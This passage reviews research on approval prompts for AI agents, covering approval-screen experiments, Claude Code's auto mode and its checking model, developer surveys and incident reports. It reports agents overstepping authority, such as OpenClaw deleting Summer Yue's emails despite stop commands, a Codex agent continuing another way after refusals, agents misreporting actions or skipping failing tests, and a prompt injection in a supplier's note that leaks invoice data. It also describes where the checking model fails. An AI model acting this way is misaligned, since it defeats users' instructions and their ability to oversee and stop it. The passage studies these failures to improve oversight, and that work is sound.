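Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how the content of an approval request affects decisions. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name looks harmless, so the user can't see the problem without knowing how the agent made the file.

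The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers and gave each of them one of four approval screens. Each person decided on 12 requests, half of which would have broken the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Typical decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The description and its exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
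| Those, the original instruction and a log of all the steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last screen showed the user's instruction word for word, the names of the file and recipient, and a statement that the file contained data from the raw invoice rows, linked to the steps that supported it. The screen didn't label the request as a violation, so the user still had to judge whether it conflicted with the instruction.

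Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of organising it around the consequence is less certain. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the last screen cut approvals of bad requests by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range ran from a cut of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. People decided about five seconds faster with the last screen.

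Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the bad requests. When the problem depended on a chain of several steps, they approved seven of 30 bad requests with either the log or the last screen. The software that tracks where files come from detected only 89% of violations in a separate test, and it can't warn the user about the rest.

The fuller screens also take time and lead people to refuse more good requests. Suppose one request in 100 is bad and people behave as they did in the experiment. For about every 325 requests, replacing the short description with the last screen would stop one more bad action, but it would also add an hour and a half of reading and about 19 refusals of good requests. That would be worthwhile if the bad action exposed a company's accounts but not if it chose the wrong seat, so the fuller screen makes most sense for actions that could do serious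 harm.

 

Some real prompts give the user even less information than the short description did. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that coding agents often show the proposed command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

### What a good request contains

In the train example, a request that reads "Continue to payment?" would force the user to reopen the task and work out which train the agent had chosen, what it cost and why the agent had stopped. A better request would contain the following:

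| Part | Train example |
|---|---|
| Action | Buy one ticket from Leeds to London for £71, leaving at 8:15 on Thursday 10 December |
| What changed | The fare was £48 when the agent chose this train |
| Consequence | The agent will charge the user's card now, and the ticket is non-refundable |
| Alternatives | Buy the 9:45 for £52, which arrives an hour and a half later, or buy nothing |

The request should also quote the user's instruction, "Thursday morning", next to the date of the ticket. The user can then see if the agent has chosen Friday by mistake, provided the date comes from the ticket page.

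The evidence for these parts varies in strength. Hossain's experiment supports showing the exact action, the original instruction and the relevant history, and gives weaker support for stating the consequence separately. The evidence for showing what changed comes mainly from interviews. Three participants in Grunde-McLaughlin's first study wanted to see more clearly how the agent had revised its plan. Four wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent asked for approval, because they could only accept or reject its proposal. Morae's results also support offering alternatives, though they don't isolate the effect of doing so.

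Button labels could give much of this information. "Buy the 8:15 for £71", "Buy the 9:45 for £52" and "Don't buy" are harder to misread than "Yes" and "No". An agent that has assumed the user has no railcard should mention this only if a railcard would change the price enough to matter. A request that lists every assumption would soon be as hard to read as the full log.

A link that opens the ticket page at the list of trains lets a doubtful user check the alternatives or take control without restarting the search.

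## Approval prompts in deployed coding agents

A clear request only helps people who read it. Coding agents offer the best evidence on whether people keep reading when requests arrive all day, because software developers adopted agents earlier than most other workers and use them heavily. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for approval by default before it changed a file or ran a command, such as one that runs a test or deletes a folder. The prompt appears in the same window as the conversation and blocks the agent until the user answers, but it leaves the user's other windows alone. The data on Claude Code therefore concern approval prompts inside the agent's own window, not foreground takeovers.

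### What a high approval rate means

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. Anthropic thinks a rate this high suggests that many users click by reflex.

A high approval rate alone can't prove that users approve requests without reading them, though they may well do so. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are bad. A user who reads them all and makes no mistakes will approve 97%. So will a user who refuses 30 at random, but that user will stop only about one of the bad requests on average.

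Bad requests are probably much rarer than that. Anthropic says most prompts are likely to be for safe, routine commands. Its February 2026 study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, examined nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on the company's models, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. An AI model made those judgments, and the agents did many kinds of work besides coding, but a careful user could probably approve almost everything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes prompts that show only a command and not its effect on the user's files. Someone can read such a prompt closely and still approve the wrong thing.

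Claude Code can present a plan before it starts changing anything, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more, which seems likely because a plan arrives at a natural breakpoint and covers the whole task. But a plan also gives people more to disagree with. A developer may reject one to get a slightly better version, while hardly anyone has a view on a command that lists the files in a folder. The gap therefore doesn't show that permission prompts would get the same scrutiny if they looked more like plans.

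Users' settings are a clearer sign that they are tired of the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. About 62% of users had either turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. Many of these people are realistically choosing between prompts they don't read and no prompts.

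*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was 61%. Developers who inspected the agent's changes line by line were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secret files without looking closely.

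Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. Wu and colleagues suspected that heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more requests, but the difference remained after they adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. These are self-reports, so they support the usage data but don't add a precise measure. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), practitioners describe clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time.

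### A dangerous command in mid-session

Anthropic also tested this more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers, through a research company, to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. That command did not run even if the tester approved it.

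Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused when it came early in the session, and about 5% refused when it came after 50 or more prompts.

The drop resembles the habituation researchers have found with browser warnings. But fatigue during the session explains only a small part of the result, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. Testers would still have approved most dangerous commands if the prompts had been spaced out or each day had started afresh. Some testers may already have had a habit of approving prompts from their own work, and others may not have understood the command.

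Testers may also have assumed that nothing in a study could do real damage. They weren't working on their own projects and had no files to lose. People in the older browser studies took more care when their own bank accounts were involved, so developers protecting their own work would probably refuse more often than these testers did.

The effect of repetition is also less certain than the two percentages suggest. Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Anthropic's post doesn't explain how the researchers timed the swap, or how many testers had already seen 50 prompts by then. If the timing depended on how far testers got, the late group may have contained more people who click quickly, and the drop would then overstate the effect of repetition.

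Anthropic was also assessing its own product, and the result supports the automated check it was about to make the default. The research company recorded the testers' answers, which is some protection, but nobody has published an independent replication.

For designers, the experiment's biggest gap is that it didn't compare different prompts. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' tests of installation dialogs suggest that design can matter a great deal. A prompt that named the folder about to be deleted, or that looked different from the 50 before it, might have stopped many more of Anthropic's testers. The 13.6% figure measures how people respond to one familiar kind of prompt in the middle of other work.

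That setting probably matters a good deal. Even with the shortest approval screen, volunteers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues refused 45% of bad requests, about three times the rate among Anthropic's testers. But the volunteers had no other work to do, and bad requests were common. The testers were trying to finish a coding task and had one bad request among dozens of harmless ones, which is much closer to ordinary use.

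The result also affects the earlier calculation of when to interrupt the user. In that invented example, a notification was worth sending if acting without asking had an expected loss of more than about two minutes. That threshold would rise to about 15 minutes if users caught only 13.6% of the mistakes, and to 40 minutes if they caught 5%. So if an agent asks about everything, even its important questions may be hardly worth asking.

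### Letting software answer most prompts

Anthropic responded by taking most of these decisions away from the user. Auto mode, which it introduced in March 2026, handles the agent's actions in three ways, as Anthropic describes:

1. The agent can read and search files without asking, and do anything that the user's narrower rules allow.
2. It can edit files inside the project folder, because developers can usually restore an earlier version.
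3. A second AI model checks everything else before it happens, including most commands and requests to websites.

The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but mistaken explanation can't influence it. If it blocks an action, the agent tries a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. The check is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending private code to an outside service. To take one of these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, which takes more thought than clicking "Yes".

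In the experiment with the paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It also has to avoid blocking harmless actions, or users would soon turn it off. In Anthropic's March tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions. It missed 17% of 52 other real actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, someone who asks an agent to "clean up" a set of code changes hasn't necessarily agreed to overwriting the history of those changes. The same problem would arise with the train. "Book me a train on Thursday morning" clearly authorises a purchase, but much less clearly a non-refundable ticket at £71 when the fare was £48 a few minutes ago. A second model can't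 settle this any better than the first if the user never said what they would accept.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. A model graded the harm, and the sample came only from users who had agreed to share their data.

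Users' choices could explain much of that gap. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed customers for Anthropic, one of whom switches to checking each action by hand when he works on live systems. If many people do this, sessions with manual approval will include more of the work where a mistake causes serious harm, even if people review it well.

The other customers also kept some decisions for themselves. One reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. Another configured auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers to promote the feature, but their exceptions are sensible, since nobody can take back an email that a colleague has already read.

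Besides safety, Anthropic had a practical reason to reduce the prompts, because an agent can't work while it waits for an answer. By August 2026, the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) notes that the agents spent more time waiting for people than working, and that Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues never discuss whether keeping them busy matters to the business. An idle agent wastes much less than an idle employee, so waiting time alone is a poor reason to skip an approval.

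Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions in auto mode as it did under the old default. Anthropic's announcement gives no figures on whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

### The new default and its critics

Auto mode became the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers on 14 August 2026, as Hall (2026) reported in *PSA*. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week. Administrators of large companies' accounts would get a warning before the change reached them.

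The company's published data cover only Claude Code, so the case for the other apps is weaker. Software developers can test an agent's work and undo many of its mistakes. An agent that books travel or answers email takes irreversible actions more often, and the facts that make such an action wrong, like a ten o'clock meeting, may not appear in the conversation.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that the system resists malicious instructions hidden in files and web pages. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

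Anthropic defends auto mode by comparing it with how people actually handle approval prompts. Before the announcement, an Anthropic employee told Willison that the main risks were far lower with auto mode than with the average human reviewer. But in March, the company wrote that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who check every action carefully, and in August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

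That advice relies on manual review, which the testers did badly when a dangerous command appeared without warning. A developer who switches to manual review for one risky job has already decided to pay attention, but the usage data don't show how well people perform such deliberate reviews.

Willison's alternative would also help with the train. If the user gives the agent a payment card with a £60 limit, it can't buy the £71 ticket, whether or not anyone reads the request. The agent could still buy a £52 ticket for the wrong day, so the user would need to check the booking.

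### How often agents ask and users interrupt

Permission prompts come from rules built into the product. An agent can also stop to ask the user for information or a choice. The Anthropic study from February used Claude to sort 500,000 of its own stops in Claude Code and 500,000 interruptions by users by reason. The table lists the most common reasons.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
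|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct it or add technical context | 32% |
| To get test results or other diagnostic information | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval | 11% | They had changed their requirements | 5% |

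Only about one in nine of Claude's stops was to get approval, and most were to ask questions. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests it had some sense of when it needed help. The counts don't show whether it asked at the right moments or whether the questions were necessary.

An independent dataset suggests that agents ask much less often. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains records of coding sessions that developers chose to publish. The dataset, first released in April, covered almost 18,000 sessions by September. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, and users interrupted it in 4.5%.

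Baumann and colleagues note that Claude stopped far less often in their data than in Anthropic's. They may have counted only the questions Claude asks through a special multiple-choice form, not those in its ordinary replies. The users also differ, since SWE-chat contains early adopters working on public projects, and about 16% of its sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool.

Users objected much more often after the agent had finished. In about 46% of turns, their next message corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something was broken. Counting interruptions, users objected in half of all turns. The 46% is rough because the AI model that classified the messages agreed with human judges only 79% of the time on whether a message was an objection. Even so, people who let an agent work without approving each step are evidently still willing to correct it.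 But a correction may come too late if the agent has already bought a ticket.

In SWE-chat, presenting a finished plan made up only 0.1% of Claude's actions, but it was the last action before 14.7% of interruptions. Some of these interruptions may be users rejecting the plan, which would fit Anthropic's figure of 39%. Stopping the agent at that point also wastes little work, because it hasn't changed any code yet.

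### What changes with experience

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer actions individually. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions.

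Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which people stop approving each step and start watching for problems. The Decoder, a news site, instead emphasized that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Both interpretations fit the figures, since interruptions nearly doubled but more than 90% of turns still ran without one. Users who have turned off approval also have to interrupt to stop an action they could previously have refused at a prompt, so some of the additional interruptions may simply replace refusals.

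The comparison may not show individuals changing. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the February study must have averaged about five a day, and such people may have been happy to skip approvals from the start. The old default adds to the apparent change, because new users began with approvals on and needed time to find the setting that turned them off.

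Monitoring an agent for problems also requires the user to see its work. A developer can follow the agent in a window they already have open, but someone writing a report while an agent books a train on a virtual display sees none of what it does. If that user turned off approvals, they would be neither approving the agent's actions nor watching them.

Even when people take a question seriously, they may not answer it independently. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, published by Anthropic in October 2026) reports a randomised trial with 50 professional data analysts. Each analyst worked with a coding agent to decide whether a policy should continue. At four points in the analysis, and again for the final recommendation, the analyst had two defensible options. The researchers chose at random which one the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for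 it.

On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. More than half felt that the final recommendation was more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

Both options were reasonable here, so following the agent wasn't a mistake, and some analysts may have found its arguments convincing. But a user who rejects many plans and answers every question could still be letting the agent make most of the decisions. If the agent asks about the 8:15 and the 9:45 and recommends one, the recommendation may determine which one the user picks. When the choice depends on the user's own preferences, the agent should probably give the times and prices and offer its opinion only if the user asks.

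## Interviews, surveys and incident reports

Approval records show what people clicked, but not whether they wanted the agent to ask. Interviews and surveys can help find that out. They also reveal regrets and accidents that experiments rarely produce. However, people don't always judge their own attention accurately.

### When people want the agent to ask

In *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave 20 employees of a large technology company a web agent that was really a researcher in another room. Half of them looked for a holiday home and half shopped for a tablet computer. The "agent" did some tasks correctly and made deliberate mistakes in others, such as choosing the wrong dates or getting stuck in a loop when it couldn't find a waterfront home for under $500 a night. It also reached risky steps, such as paying or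 opening a chat with customer service. Participants could watch its screen, interrupt it and comment aloud as it worked. Liang and colleagues used the same sessions to check their taxonomy, so the two papers count as one study.

Participants consistently wanted the agent to get permission before doing anything irreversible, such as buying something they couldn't cancel. They also wanted a warning before it contacted another person. But they didn't want to confirm every step. One wanted the agent to log in, add the payment method and say nothing until the final click. Another thought people would soon let an agent buy a pizza without asking but would hesitate over larger purchases. For the train ticket, this suggests that the agent should ask once, just before it pays £71, and not ask about cookies or the passenger's name.

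People disagreed more about what the agent should do when an instruction was ambiguous. A request to find a place in "Springfield", for example, could refer to any of several towns. Some participants wanted the agent to work out which one from their location or calendar, as a human assistant would. Others wanted it to stop, especially if they were still exploring, because they might never learn that there had been another option. Familiarity with the task also mattered. One participant wanted to go step by step when registering a bus card for the first time, even though little was at stake. How many questions the agent should ask therefore depends on the user as well as the action.

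Participants also suggested that the agent could ask more questions when the user was paying attention. If the user was away, it could make low-risk decisions alone and report them later, but it should always hand risky steps back to the user. One participant wanted the screen to dim whenever control passed between the user and the agent, to show who was in control. This was the closest anyone came to asking for a foreground takeover.

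These sessions provide little evidence about how a request should reach a busy person, because participants had no other work to do. The participants were also employees of the company running the study, which may have influenced their answers.

Software developers set similar limits on agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* combined interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. In the survey, 98% were more willing to grant access if the agent could only read files, and 69% were less willing to let it delete them. About 62% would never give it sensitive data, and 56% would never give it full administrator rights. Two-thirds were less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task. Interviewees also cared about whether they could undo the action, but few approval prompts include this information.

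### Good work that nobody approved

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) tested what happens when an agent doesn't ask. Twenty computer science undergraduates used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can send email and change files. None had used a comparable agent. The students rated it from 1 to 5 after each of five tasks.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
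|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing a draft. All 20 students named the missing confirmation as the riskiest part of the task, although most thought the email was adequate or good. One student had told the agent to send the email but still thought the agent should have stopped first, in case they wanted to add or remove something. After the session, students rated their preference for approving important actions at an average of 4.60 out of 5.

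Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning that the user accepts that the agent did the work competently but regrets that it acted without asking. The students' comments support the idea, but the ratings are less clear because the email also got the lowest score for success. Some of the distrust may have been about the email itself. Every student used the version without a preview, so the study can't show how much a preview would have helped.

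The researchers considered the submission check the task with the highest stakes, yet it was the one where students least wanted the agent to ask first. The agent only identified the right file, which students could check before handing it in. An important task therefore doesn't necessarily need an approval request, as long as the user still makes the final decision. For example, an agent can compare train tickets without permission if it stops before buying one. The researchers caution that the submission check and the email task differed in several ways, including that the email reached another person.

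Eight students were also surprised that the agent had saved their schedule as a file. A short notice would have prevented the surprise. When asked what safeguards they wanted, 15 students chose better previews and 13 chose stronger confirmation prompts. Neither has to fill the screen, and an ordinary window with the draft and a "Send" button would have addressed the main complaint.

### Failures that users notice and miss

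Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, looked for a wider range of failures in 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities. An AI model found 6,623 failures in 4,367 of the posts. The researchers developed 23 categories in seven groups.

| Group of failures | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wasting time or resources, or stopping early | 29.0% | Keeps running without making progress |
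| Not following instructions or plans | 26.8% | Departs from a plan the user approved |
| Misreporting | 17.3% | Reports an action it never took |
| Misjudging its authority | 15.7% | Takes a serious step without asking |
| Poor social judgement | 6.8% | Sounds certain when it is wrong |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | Reveals customers' names |
| Gaming the goal | 1.9% | Skips failing tests so that the rest pass |

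Acting without asking made up 4.2% of the failures, and asking needlessly made up 1.2%. Posts are a poor guide to how often either happens, because people are probably more likely to write about a deleted folder than an unnecessary question. The difference is therefore weak evidence that agents should ask more.

Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, who each read scenarios from five categories. How often a category appeared on Reddit had almost no relation to how many people had experienced it. Participants' memories were no better a guide. For example, 13 of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, but nobody in the survey had mentioned it when asked to recall a failure. Interviews that rely on memory may also miss common problems.

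The survey gives better evidence on how serious the two mistakes are. Participants rated needless asking 1.93 out of 5 for severity, among the lowest of all the categories. They considered acting without asking more serious and harder to notice. This gives some support for asking when in doubt, but participants were judging a scenario and might have been less forgiving if they had faced dozens of needless questions in a day.

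Across all 23 categories, people expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice. This is a problem for any design that relies on the user to step in. One of Cheng's participants said the interrupt button was "definitely not enough" if the user wasn't watching.

Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of test runs with four recent models, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). Researchers based the 286 test tasks on 44 cases, many of them from real life. They chose situations likely to lead an agent to overstep, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

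The most common single failure on Reddit, at 15.4%, was an agent that kept running without making progress. Of the 17 people who rated this category, 11 had experienced it. Asking for help would save time here, and the agent can decide when to ask by counting its failed attempts, as Sidekick does, without needing to understand the user's preferences.

People who had experienced a failure most often responded by changing the agent's instructions, which made up 36% of their longer-term remedies. When the agent had misjudged its authority, they tended to change its permissions instead. That is probably better, because an agent can lose an instruction.

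### An instruction to wait

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked the agent OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. This had worked for weeks in a test inbox, according to *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026). When Yue gave the agent her real inbox, it began deleting emails.

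In an account reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue described using her phone to try to stop the agent. At 6:00 pm she asked it what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and finally "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent carried on, and she had to run to the computer it was working on, "like I was defusing a bomb".

Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, puts the loss at hundreds of emails. The smaller figure seems more likely, because one of the commands in Yue's screenshot excluded recent emails and those on a list to keep. That command also moved messages to the trash, so she may have been able to recover some.

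Yue says the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens a long conversation to fit the model's limits, and that her instruction to wait was lost in the process. She wasn't certain of the whole story. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find, but might have missed one. SmarterArticles reports that the agent later told her it remembered the rule and had broken it. That is weak evidence against her explanation, because her question had just reminded the agent of the rule.

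Experiments on notifications and takeovers start with a visible request. Yue's agent never asked for approval, so a better display wouldn't have helped. If the software had let the agent read email but blocked deletion until she approved it, the agent would have needed her approval even if it forgot to ask.

The case also shows that alerting someone remotely does little good if they can't stop the agent remotely. Within minutes, Yue knew what was happening and had her phone in her hand. OpenClaw's documentation now lists phrases that stop a task when the user sends one as a separate message, and all three of Yue's commands are among them. The developers probably added them because of her posts. But someone in a panic may type a phrase that isn't on the list. A stop button outside the conversation would be safer, particularly if it also confirmed that the agent had stopped.

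Yue called it a "rookie mistake" to move from the test inbox to the real one. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, says her instructions to check with her first were inadequate for an inbox of that size. Researchers face the same difficulty, because an agent that pauses correctly in an eight-step task may not do so after several hours of work. The incident is well known partly because of Yue's job, and it can't show how often agents lose instructions.

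An agent may continue a task after the user refuses a request. A developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The developer couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Similarly, someone who refuses a £71 ticket might find that the agent has bought the £52 one. The agent should therefore offer "Don't buy this ticket" and "Don't buy any ticket" as separate answers.

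### Wanting approval and not reading it

Developers say they care about permission requests, but many admit they don't read them carefully. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 22% refused to give blanket permission and preferred the agent to ask each time. 48% said they read requests carefully, while 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. In response to a later, more general question about attention, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions. Some people presumably count skimming as close attention, or gave the answer they thought they should.

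An experiment by Yan, which the same paper cites, found both attitudes among 113 people who supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. When participants could set rules in advance, they chose "ask" for most of the rules. Yet participants explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. The rules blocked fewer of these actions than having people review each one or letting an AI model decide.

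These findings conflict less than they seem to. The students wanted to approve important actions but were fairly relaxed about letting the agent search files or plan a schedule. A person can want to check every outgoing email and still have no interest in the routine commands behind most of a coding agent's prompts. As with browser warnings, problems start when requests to approve important and routine actions look the same.

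Choosing "ask me" in advance also takes no effort, but reading the requests later does, because the user is then trying to finish something else. One developer who read each request called it "exhausting". Another said that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. A third, who had three hours to deliver some work, didn't plan to read anything.

Inexperience probably also makes people more enthusiastic about approvals. Pochampally's students sent one email in a 45-minute session, so they had no time to tire of confirming. A more experienced developer recalled worrying about permissions at first, but said "I stopped caring" after repeatedly seeing the same kinds of request.

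People may also value being able to say no even if they rarely do, so someone who clicks "Yes" without reading may still want the agent to keep asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since users may just be tired or facing a deadline.

An agent could help people choose more realistically by showing them what each rule would involve. Someone deciding whether the agent should ask before opening each website might choose differently after learning that the rule would have produced 60 requests last week.
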